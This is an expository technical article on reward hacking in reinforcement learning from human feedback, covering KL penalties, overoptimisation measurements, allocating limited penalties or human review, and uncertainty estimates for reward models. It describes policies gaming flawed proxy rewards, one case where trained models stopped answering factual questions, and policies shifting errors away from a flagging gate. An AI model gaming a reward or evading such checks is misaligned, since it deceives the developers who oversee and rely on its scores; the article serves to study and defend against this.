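# Applying penalties, human review or refusal only where the reward signal looks unreliable

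## Learned rewards, their errors and the penalties that guard against them

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns by trial and scoring to produce outputs that earn a high numerical reward. The system being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. No such rules exist for most of what people want from a language model or an image generator, so developers fit a second model to human judgements and train the policy on that model's score. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for a true quality that nobody can measure directly. It contains errors, and training tends to push the policy toward outputs that it scores too highly. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

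The usual protection against errors in a learned reward is to penalise every output for moving away from the system's earlier behaviour. Newer work applies penalties, human review or refusal only where the reward looks unreliable.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Good numerical ratings of single answers are scarce, so developers mostly collect comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired contests, in which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

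P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. The data determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt does not change any predicted preference.

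The policy then trains against this model. It generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers that of the others. A cruder method, best-of-n sampling, does not change the policy but draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods select by score alone, so they favor a response that scores high because of an error as much as one that deserves the same score.

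A reward model is most likely to make errors on outputs unlike its training data. A preference dataset covers a small part of what a policy can write, and beyond that part the reward model has to extrapolate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If the longer answer was better in every comparison the annotators saw, the reward model will score length highly, and within its data it will be right. Training then moves the policy towards answers longer than any in the comparisons, where extra words no longer help but still raise the score. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies produce very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

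A reward model can also fail before any policy has trained against it. Xu and colleagues cite a test that sets small differences in content against differences in style. On its hard subset, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of the time, picked the right response in 46.6% of cases, slightly below chance.

Some errors do no harm. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus a constant, the scores are wrong but still rank responses correctly, so the top-scoring response is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that the harm an error does depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

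### The KL penalty

The standard safeguard subtracts a cost for distance from a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response and π the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one puts weight on responses that the old one rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price. The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

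π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one.

For any two outputs Z(x) cancels, and their relative probability depends only on the reference policy, the difference in reward and β. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a method for training image generators, use this ratio to locate reward hacking: it arises where the proxy reward puts two outputs in the wrong order. Take a good output A and a bad output B, and let the proxy reward wrongly score B one point higher. These are the probabilities that the best policy gives to B:

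| Reference probability of B | Weak penalty (β = 0.2) | Strong penalty (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.16% |

With a weak penalty, a one-point reward error makes a policy that was initially indifferent produce the bad output, B, almost every time. The strong penalty limits this to 62%. If the reference policy almost never produced B, the strong penalty almost cancels the effect of the error. This is useful because annotators usually compare responses drawn from the reference policy or something close to it, so the reward model has the least training data on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

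Coefficients in real language-model training are much smaller than these. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, set β to 0.005 in their main runs. But divergence adds up over every word of a response, and with that β a total divergence of 100 still lowers the reward by half a point.

### How the proxy and the true reward come apart

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of the damage. Human labels were too expensive for the number of readings they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human annotators. Its score, the "gold" reward, counted as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model as well. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the proxy reward was pushed up. Writing d for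 the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold reward with two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model, and b measures how fast the damage accumulates. For best-of-n sampling, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller b. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models were barely better than chance.

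Random noise in the score cannot by itself explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward. When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward raises the expected true reward by half a point. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs moving outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

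The pattern also appears in models newer than those of 2022. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a language model as judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one that played no part in training marked the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. The stronger judge is also an imperfect measure of quality, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores up or down by the same amount, so it could not explain why they fell while the training judge's scores rose.

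A KL penalty can keep gold reward from collapsing. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, gold reward levelled off instead, and they credit the penalty. Gold reward later fell by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with β at 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with β at 0.01 or 0.05. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Behaviour can still change greatly while average reward stays flat. Policies trained against one of the two proxies often stopped answering plain factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. The share of questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one model family and from 21% to 98% for the other.

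Gao and colleagues had found less benefit in the penalty. In their runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty's coefficient, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, a uniform penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't raise the gold reward it earns at a given distance.

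How much distance is safe depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K from its reference, guided by M comparisons, can gain no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

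where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm grows slowly: five hundred times as many comparisons extend the useful range of K by only about 6. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold reward followed the predicted square root of log M closely.

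### Fixed datasets and learned simulators

The same problem appears in two older settings, where much of the work on selective caution began. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results, and the policy cannot try new actions during training. Hospital records are the standard example, because it would be unsafe to let a half-trained policy treat patients. Model-based reinforcement learning first learns a simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then plans or trains inside it.

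Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* why offline methods overrate actions that the data barely covers. Many of these methods estimate the value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward that will follow. They add the reward received in one state to the estimated value of the policy's action in the next. If the records contain no case of that next action, its value is a guess, and the policy prefers whichever action has the highest estimate. Suppose three untried treatments are each truly worth 10, and the estimates are 7, 10 and 13. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the treatment estimated at 13. That overestimate then enters the estimates for earlier states, and further rounds of training build on it. Because offline training uses only existing records, the policy never tries the treatment and finds the mistake,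 as it would if it could act in the world.

A policy can exploit a learned simulator in the same way. Training steers the policy towards states and actions where the simulator wrongly predicts a good outcome, so it performs worse in reality than in simulation.

Mistakes also compound over time, because one unfamiliar action leads to an unfamiliar state. Levine and colleagues restate a result for a policy trained to imitate data labelled with the best action in every state. If the policy errs at a rate ε on familiar states, the worst-case number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can also collect labels in the states it reaches itself, the number grows as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1.

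The remedies resemble the KL penalty in that they hold the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset or lower the estimated value of actions the dataset covers poorly.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Applying caution selectively requires measuring where an estimate is weak, and an estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. For example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of cooking advice has epistemic uncertainty when it scores a legal contract, and training it on comparisons of contracts would reduce that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. If readers are evenly split over which of two poems is better, collecting more judgments won't reduce the uncertainty about which one a given reader will prefer.

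A reward model's predicted preference can be near 50% either because the model had too little relevant training data or because people disagree, so such a prediction is a poor guide to which is the case. Xu and colleagues separate the two by measuring how far a pair of responses lies from the training data. They act on that distance alone, reasoning that a better judge may correct errors caused by missing data but can add little where people disagree.

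### What uniform caution costs

The penalty in the table above works the same way when the proxy reward is right. If B really is the better output, the strong penalty still holds the policy to producing it 62% of the time, when it should do so nearly every time. If the reference policy almost never produced B, the new policy will almost never produce it either. New behaviour is by definition rare under the old policy, so a uniform penalty does the most harm when the better behaviour is new.

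In image generation, He and colleagues describe how the penalty grows as the policy improves and moves away from a fixed reference, until it dominates the training signal and slows learning. They illustrate the dilemma with a small artificial task in which several separate clusters of outputs earn a high reward. Standard training failed to raise the reward when β was large, and when β was small the outputs collapsed onto too few of the clusters. They propose applying the penalty only to samples with a suspect reward, since a proxy that ranks two outputs correctly needs no correction.

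Offline learning has a form of the same problem. A policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour can be little better than that behaviour, which Levine and colleagues note may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. Methods that lower value estimates to guard against overestimates can also mark down good actions merely because they are rare in a small dataset. Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was among the bigger obstacles to better results, and they listed as an open question how to adjust the degree of conservatism during learning.

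## What a conservatism budget is and when concentrating it pays

A conservatism budget is the total amount of caution that developers can accept to guard against a faulty reward, given the downsides of being cautious. The term isn't established, but several papers address the same problem under other names.

### What the budget counts

In training, the budget is the average penalty strength across samples, where each sample's strength ranges from 0 (no penalty) to 1 (the full penalty). A budget of 0.1 allows a strength of 0.1 on every sample, or the full penalty on one sample in ten and none on the rest. *ARES* (2025), which presents a training method for reasoning models, gives this view a mathematical basis: adding a KL penalty to the objective is equivalent to capping how far the policy may diverge from its reference, with a tighter cap corresponding to a larger penalty coefficient β.

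When people check outputs, the budget is a number of reviews. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) expresses the limit as either a maximum share of documents sent to a reviewer or a maximum number of reviewer-hours, since some documents take longer than others.

For a system that can decline to answer, the budget is the share of inputs it may refuse. Refusing takes no reviewer's time, but it withholds good answers along with bad ones. A developer with enough reviewers to check 10% of outputs may still be unable to accept a 10% refusal rate.

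### Four ways to spend it

The ordinary KL penalty applies the same caution to every input. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with suppressing only updates where the reward model is unreliable.

Random spot checks apply full caution to inputs picked by chance. They stop errors only in proportion to the number of inputs checked, but they also reveal how common errors are. For this reason, *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which studies how to divide limited human effort over AI assessments, recommends full reviews of a random fraction of cases.

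A gate applies full caution to flagged inputs and none to the rest. GARDO (He et al.) applies the KL penalty to the roughly 10% of samples in each batch with the most suspect rewards.

A graded discount grows smoothly with estimated uncertainty and has no cut-off. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses one in best-of-n sampling, replacing the reward r with

r − λ · α

where α is the estimated uncertainty of the score and λ sets how heavily it counts. A response with twice the uncertainty loses twice as many points.

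### The allocation problem

Let u be the level of caution on an input. Each level averts some expected harm b(u) and uses an amount c(u) of the budget B. The problem is to choose the levels for all inputs that avert the most expected harm in total without exceeding the budget.

Naval planners worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1946 Bernard Koopman wrote up US Navy studies on how to divide a limited search over areas of sea that might hold a submarine or a downed pilot. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, posed the question more generally, for any limited effort that two related tasks must share. A standard solution uses a Lagrange multiplier. Each input gets the level of caution that maximises harm averted minus the multiplier times the budget used. The multiplier goes up if the total exceeds the budget and down if some budget is left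 over. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that the technique is not limited to smooth functions.

The best way to distribute a conservatism budget depends on the returns to caution. If returns are linear, so that the last unit of caution on any one input averts as much harm as the first, the best plan is to rank inputs by harm averted per unit of budget and treat them fully from the top until the budget runs out. Any other plan uses some of the budget on a lower-ranked input while a higher-ranked one is not yet fully treated, and moving that portion up the ranking would avert more harm. With linear returns, the best plan is therefore a gate whose cut-off depends on the size of the budget.

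Reviews complicate this slightly, because they can't be split. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, point out that when reviews take different amounts of time, the ranking only approximates the best selection, though it does so well. For example, a reviewer might have ten hours and three documents. Checking the first takes six hours and averts 7 units of harm, while checking each of the others takes five hours and averts 5. The first document has the best ratio, but choosing it leaves four hours, too few for either of the others. Checking the other two averts 10 units. With thousands of short reviews, the loss from unused time is small.

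### Diminishing returns

The first bit of caution applied to an input often averts more harm than the next. When this is so, the best plan equalises marginal benefit, meaning that one more unit of the budget would avert the same harm on every input that receives any caution. Otherwise, shifting some of the budget from an input with lower marginal benefit to one with higher marginal benefit would avert more harm overall.

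Koopman's search model is a worked case. A searcher who moves at random keeps crossing water already covered, so an effort u finds a target in the area with probability 1 − exp(−u), which rises ever more slowly. Carry this over to penalties: let h be the expected harm from an output, let strength u avert the share 1 − exp(−u) of it, and let u go as high as the budget allows. One more small unit of penalty then averts h · exp(−u) per unit. Setting that equal to the price λ gives

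u = log(h / λ) if h is greater than λ, and u = 0 otherwise

which has the same form as the search rule that Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives. Take three outputs with expected harms of 8, 4 and 1. While the total strength available is below 0.69, all of it belongs on the first output. A total of 2 divides into 1.35 for the first and 0.65 for the second. The third gets nothing until the total passes 3.47. A small budget thus calls for concentration even when returns diminish, and a larger one spreads out.

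This rule is graded, but it still leaves the least harmful outputs untreated. The cut-off disappears if the first bit of caution uses almost none of the budget. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes such a case for language models that build up a text over many refinement steps. Steering the model with strength α at one step produces a KL divergence of about ½ · c · α² between steered and unsteered output, where c varies by step. The divergence is quadratic because it has its minimum, zero, at zero strength, so it starts out flat. If budget use follows this pattern and harm averted rises in proportion to strength, the best strength on each input is its harm averted per unit of strength divided by λc. Every input with some expected harm then receives some caution, which is a graded discount in the strict sense.

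*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these ways of spending in an experiment on copyright. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from protected books. To limit this, the method runs a strong model trained on mixed sources beside a weaker, "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. It blends the two models' probabilities for each token, staying as close to the strong model as a limit on KL divergence from the safe model allows. The limits for a whole passage add up to a fixed budget. This budget sets how far the output may diverge from the safe model, so a smaller budget means more caution.

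An equal limit at every step, which the paper calls "often overly conservative", wastes whatever the easy steps don't use. The paper's rule carries the unused amount forward. With an allowance of one unit per step, if each of the first three steps used only 0.2, the fourth may use 3.4. The rule also starts with a deduction when the prompt looks like text the strong model has memorised. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and a 70-billion-parameter strong one, this rule gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than equal limits did. It also did better than a single total limit, which lets the strong model run freely until it reaches the total. Copying clustered near the start of a passage, where a single total limit has no effect yet, so the timing of the caution probably mattered as well as its amount.

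The same experiment included an all-or-nothing switch, which used only the strong model when its divergence was within the step's limit and only the safe model otherwise. Blending the two models did better than switching between them. This is evidence that varying the amount of caution is better than switching it fully on or off when intermediate levels are available, though it comes from one pair of models and concerns copying, not errors in a reward.

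Returns can also diminish from one input to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an AI agent whose unreviewed mistakes feed into its later actions. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, k the cost of a review, h the harm from an unreviewed action and g the rate at which errors spread, the expected cost per action is

(1 − a) · k + a · h · (1 + g·a)

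Without spreading (g = 0), the policy with the lowest total cost is to review everything when h exceeds k and nothing otherwise. With spreading, the last few actions left unreviewed add the most to the total cost, so partial review can be best. In the book's example, the harm from an action is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy reviews about a fifth of actions. Comparing harm with review cost also indicates how large a budget is worth having, which developers often take as given.

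### Why uncertainty alone is the wrong ranking

Ranking inputs by uncertainty is right in one special case. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, consider a classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions and attaches an accurate probability p to "yes". They assume that reviewers never err and that every review costs the same. If all mistakes are equally bad, a review prevents min(p, 1 − p) mistakes on average, so a fixed number of reviews prevents the most mistakes when reviewers take the cases nearest 50%. A review at 50% prevents half a mistake on average, while one at 95% prevents a twentieth, so it takes twenty such reviews to prevent one mistake. Each further increase in the budget therefore prevents fewer mistakes.

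Mistakes are rarely equally bad. In a financial document, misreading a letter in a description does far less damage than turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar's rule takes account of this. Let q be the probability that a field is correct, L the loss if it is wrong, c the cost of a review and e the chance that an error remains after review. Then review pays only if

q < 1 − e − c/L

Suppose a review costs 5 and leaves an error 2% of the time. A description with a possible loss of 100 should be reviewed if its probability of being correct is below 93%. For a payment total with a possible loss of 1,000, the threshold is 97.5%. A reviewer should therefore check a payment total that is 97% likely to be correct but not a description that is 94% likely to be correct, even though the description is more likely to be wrong. If the possible loss is only 5, review is never worthwhile.

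Reviewers also find some cases harder than others. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves that when at most a share b of cases can go to people, the best rule is to send those on which the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by the widest margin. Suppose the model errs on 40% of one kind of case and people err on 38%, while on another kind the model errs on 15% and people on 1%. Sending a case of the first kind to a person prevents 0.02 mistakes on average, and sending one of the second kind prevents 0.14. Ranking cases by the model's uncertainty would put the first kind ahead of the second. Aleatoric uncertainty produces many cases of the first kind.

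Park and colleagues combine these considerations by scoring each answer as the risk that it is wrong, times how easily a reviewer could correct it, times severity, divided by cost. They tested the score on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and the budget allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by the full score sent almost the same number of wrong answers to review as ranking by risk alone, but it picked about 102 that reviewers could correct with the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

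The full score did worse than risk alone when Park and colleagues weighted wrong answers by severity. It left 67% of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 55% for risk alone, because the severe errors in this test were mostly hard to repair. The experiment is also artificial, since the researchers made the errors by altering correct answers and set the repairability weights by hand. Raising the two components of those weights by 0.2 was enough to erase the full score's advantage. The experiment shows that a queue's ranking rule can matter even when its error detection stays the same, but not how much would be gained in practice.

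### Recall and lift

Two numbers describe how well a flag concentrates errors. Recall is the fraction of all errors that fall among the flagged inputs. Lift compares recall with what chance would achieve:

lift = recall / flagged share

A flag that marks inputs at random has a lift of 1. If it marks 10% of inputs, it catches 10% of the errors on average.

Suppose a reward model has badly mis-scored 200 of 10,000 outputs, and reviewers can check 1,000 and notice every error they see. Random review finds 20 of the errors on average. A flag that marks 1,000 outputs with 60% recall sends reviewers 120 errors, a lift of 6, and leaves 80 unreviewed. Less reliable reviewers would not change this ratio. If they missed a quarter of the errors they saw, they would find 90 with the flag and 15 with random review.

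Even with this flag, 880 of the 1,000 marked outputs have sound scores, so reviewers spend time confirming good work. Refusing all the flagged outputs would block the same 120 errors but also withhold 880 good answers, so a flag that is precise enough for review may not be precise enough for refusal.

The maximum possible lift depends on how common errors are. In Park and colleagues' test, half of the answers were wrong, so flagging 20% of the answers could catch at most 40% of the errors. Flagging the 20% ranked riskiest caught 39.5%, a lift of about 2. When they reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, the same method caught 84.5% of the errors, a lift of 4.2 out of a possible 5. Lifts measured on data with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

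### How wide the gate should be

The same flag can also determine which inputs get penalties. Suppose a penalty of strength 1 prevents all the harm from an input, and a weaker one prevents harm in proportion to its strength. Suppose also that the flag marks 10% of inputs, which account for 60% of the total harm. With an average penalty budget of 0.1 per input, a gate can apply the full penalty to every flagged input and prevent 60% of the harm, while a uniform penalty of 0.1 prevents 10%.

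Now raise the budget to 0.7. A uniform penalty of 0.7 averts 70% of the harm. The gate still averts 60%, because it already treats the flagged inputs at full strength and has no rule for spending the remaining 0.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if that remainder goes evenly to the unflagged inputs:

| Average budget | Uniform penalty | Gate fixed at 10% of inputs | Same gate, remainder spread evenly |
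|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 60% | 87% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Above a budget of 0.6, the fixed gate does worse than ignoring the flag. The flagged share therefore has to grow with the budget, or the unflagged inputs need a penalty too, though a weaker one. If the inputs are ranked well by how suspect they are, widening the gate works at least as well as spreading the rest of the budget evenly over the unflagged inputs, because it adds the most suspect of them first. A developer who copies a 10% gate from a published method also adopts its assumption about the size of the budget.

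### When concentrating cannot lose

If returns are linear and the gate uses the whole budget, concentrating caution averts at least as much harm as applying it uniformly, as long as the flag has a lift of at least 1 on the errors that matter and the errors don't shift in response to the gate. With an average budget of 0.3, for example, a uniform penalty averts 30% of the harm. A gate with that budget covers 30% of inputs, and a lift of at least 1, measured in harm, means that those inputs account for at least 30% of the harm.

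Diminishing returns raise the lift that a gate needs. If harm averted grew with the square root of strength, a uniform penalty of 0.1 would avert 32% of the harm, and a gate on 10% of inputs would need a lift of more than 3.2 to beat it. The flag in the example has a lift of 6, so it would still beat the uniform penalty.

The premise about lift has to hold for the errors that matter, because an average over all errors can hide a class for which random review would have been better. In one run of Park and colleagues' test, their full score selected for review 93% of the answers with a wrong number, a lift of 4.7. It selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, a lift of zero, although the researchers had rated those errors twice as severe.

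A developer cannot confirm a flag's lift over chance from the reward signal alone. Doing so requires some outside information about correctness, such as labels from audits. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training in which an automatic checker sometimes accepts wrong responses. They prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct responses, because different assumptions about which accepted responses are correct lead to exactly the same record.

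The premise that errors stay where they are has a parallel in military planning. Pugh (1964), who worked on dividing defences among many separate sites, noted that the problem becomes harder when the attacker can choose targets after seeing how the defences are divided. A policy in training also adjusts to the gate, though without an attacker's intent. If a penalty makes flagged errors less rewarding, unflagged errors that still score highly become relatively more rewarding. Later sections test both premises.

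## How a system estimates that a reward cannot be trusted

To flag an unreliable reward, a system needs a number that it can compute while scoring an output, before anyone has supplied the right answer. Methods for reward models derive that number from disagreement between several models, distance to the training data, or a spread that the reward model itself predicts.

### Ensemble disagreement

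The most common method trains several reward models on the same preference data and measures how much their scores differ. If K models give response y to prompt x the scores r₁ to r_K, with average r̄, the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

If three models score a response 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.1. If they score it 1, 4 and 7, the average is still 4 but the standard deviation is 3. Models that start from different random weights should give similar scores where the training data determine the score, and their scores should differ more where they have to extrapolate.

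With language models, the ensemble members start out nearly identical. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained model for every member, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on its own random half of the comparisons, so the members could differ only in what fine-tuning changed. An ensemble of K such members still has to keep K full models in memory and run each one on every response.

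An ensemble of reward models takes less compute when its members share weights. Some methods train several small scoring networks on top of a single frozen model. Others train several sets of LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a frozen model's weights. Dropout uses one model and switches off random units at scoring time, so repeated passes give slightly different scores. All three methods leave the scores less room to differ than separate models would, and an error that every member makes does not show up as disagreement.

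### Scores without a fixed zero

An ensemble can also disagree widely when nothing is wrong. Since comparisons fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt, two equally good models may place those scores at different levels:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Model 2 | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

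The models agree completely about the two responses, yet the ensemble formula gives a large uncertainty for both. Xu and colleagues point out that more data would not help, because even infinitely many comparisons do not determine which of the equivalent models training will return. Putting the models on a common scale does not remove the problem either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the expected disagreement still contains a term for offsets specific to one judge and one prompt.

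The harm depends on how developers use the uncertainty estimate. If the models differ only in their offsets, every response to a prompt gets the same uncertainty, so subtracting it from the rewards doesn't change how the responses rank. A flag with one cut-off for all prompts does more harm, because it marks every response to a prompt where the offsets differ enough to exceed the cut-off, and so uses the budget on reliable scores.

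*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, describes a partial remedy that it says developers often overlook. During training, a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores pushes them to centre on zero. Both models in the table would then move towards 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the false disagreement would disappear. But the penalty acts only on training pairs, so it does not guarantee that the models share a zero point on a new prompt.

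A pairwise model avoids the problem because it takes the prompt with both responses and estimates a single number, the difference between their rewards. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so the difference has one correct value wherever there are data. The task becomes ordinary yes-or-no classification, for which statisticians already have well-founded measures of uncertainty.

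Xu and colleagues score every ordered pair of responses, so four responses to a prompt take 12 passes instead of four, and sixteen would take 240. An ensemble of ordinary reward models can provide the same protection with less computation if developers measure the spread of the difference r_k(A) − r_k(B) instead of the spread of each score.

### Distance from the training data

A single model can provide an uncertainty estimate if the system records what its training data looked like. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, work from the reward model's last layer. The model turns a prompt and response into an embedding e, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Pretraining on a vast amount of text gives embeddings that carry over well to new material,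 but the weights come only from the preference data. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how well those data determine the weights:

U(x, y) = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, b sets the scale, and the small constant λ makes M invertible. M measures how much data lie in each direction of the embedding space. For example, with two-dimensional embeddings and λ and b equal to 1, if 99 training responses have the embedding (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), a new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1 and one at (0, 1) has 0.71.

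The system computes M⁻¹ once. Each estimate then takes about d² multiplications for an embedding of length d. For a length of 4,096, that is about 17 million multiplications, a small fraction of the computation needed to run the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the reward is at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for real models the formula is better read as a way to rank responses than as a guaranteed limit.

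Because M contains embeddings but no labels, a response in a well-covered region gets a low uncertainty even if the model learned a bad rule from the comparisons there, such as a preference for length. The estimate also fails if the embedding leaves out the detail that makes an answer wrong, because the right and wrong versions then look the same in the embedding.

The offset problem can recur here. One method in *RewardUQ* uses nearly the same formula but builds the matrix from the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each comparison. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in that difference, so the matrix contains no information about it, and a single response can get a high uncertainty for that reason alone.

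Xu and colleagues apply the distance idea to a pairwise model, using a method called the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. To approximate one, the method takes the network's final internal state for a pair, forms 4,096 fixed random combinations of its entries, and takes the cosine of each. The resulting list φ replaces the embedding. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch distances, which helps to keep distance meaningful. The uncertainty of a pair is

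u = √(1 + λ · φᵀ Σ φ), where Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here qᵢ is the model's predicted preference for training pair i, the sum runs over all training pairs, and λ and τ are constants. A pair predicted at 50% counts about five times as much as one at 95%, because a clear-cut comparison gives less information about the exact size of the reward difference.

The system divides the estimated reward difference by u, which is close to 1 for familiar pairs. In a familiar pair, a response that scores three points higher has a 95% chance of being preferred. If u is 1.5, the lead shrinks to two points and the chance falls to 88%. Dividing by u lowers confidence but can never change which response scores higher, so correcting a wrong ranking requires another source of judgement.

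The method needs only one model and one pass per ordered pair, plus an extra pass over the training data to fill in the matrix. It reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the three test sets that Xu and colleagues used.

### Predicted intervals and distributions

A reward model can also learn to predict a range of ratings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model called UARM to output quantiles, values that the true rating should fall below a given fraction of the time. For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is one point too low nine times as heavily as one that is one point too high, which pushes the estimate up until about 90% of ratings lie below it. The middle quantile serves as the reward.

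Quantiles from a neural network can be systematically too narrow or too wide, so Pan and colleagues correct them by conformal prediction, which uses rated examples held out from training:

1. The quantiles divide the rating scale into slots that should each contain the same share of ratings.
2. For each held-out example, the system counts the fewest neighbouring slots, starting from the narrowest block, that cover the actual rating.
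3. It sorts these counts. For 90% coverage with 999 examples, it takes the 900th smallest.
4. For a new response, it reports the narrowest block with that many slots. The width of the block is the uncertainty.

The interval contains the true rating at least 90% of the time if new responses are statistically similar to the held-out ones. This coverage rate is an average over all responses, so it could be 99% for easy responses and far lower for hard ones. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage holds for nearly every kind of response only as the amount of calibration data grows without limit, and under further assumptions. Policy training also undermines the guarantee by making new responses less similar to the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues list severe shifts of this kind as a limitation.

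UARM trains on ratings of single responses, and the rating scale fixes the zero point, so it does not have the offset problem. However, the width of its intervals also depends on how much the ratings themselves vary. If careful raters split evenly between 2 and 5, even a perfect model trained on unlimited data would produce a wide interval.

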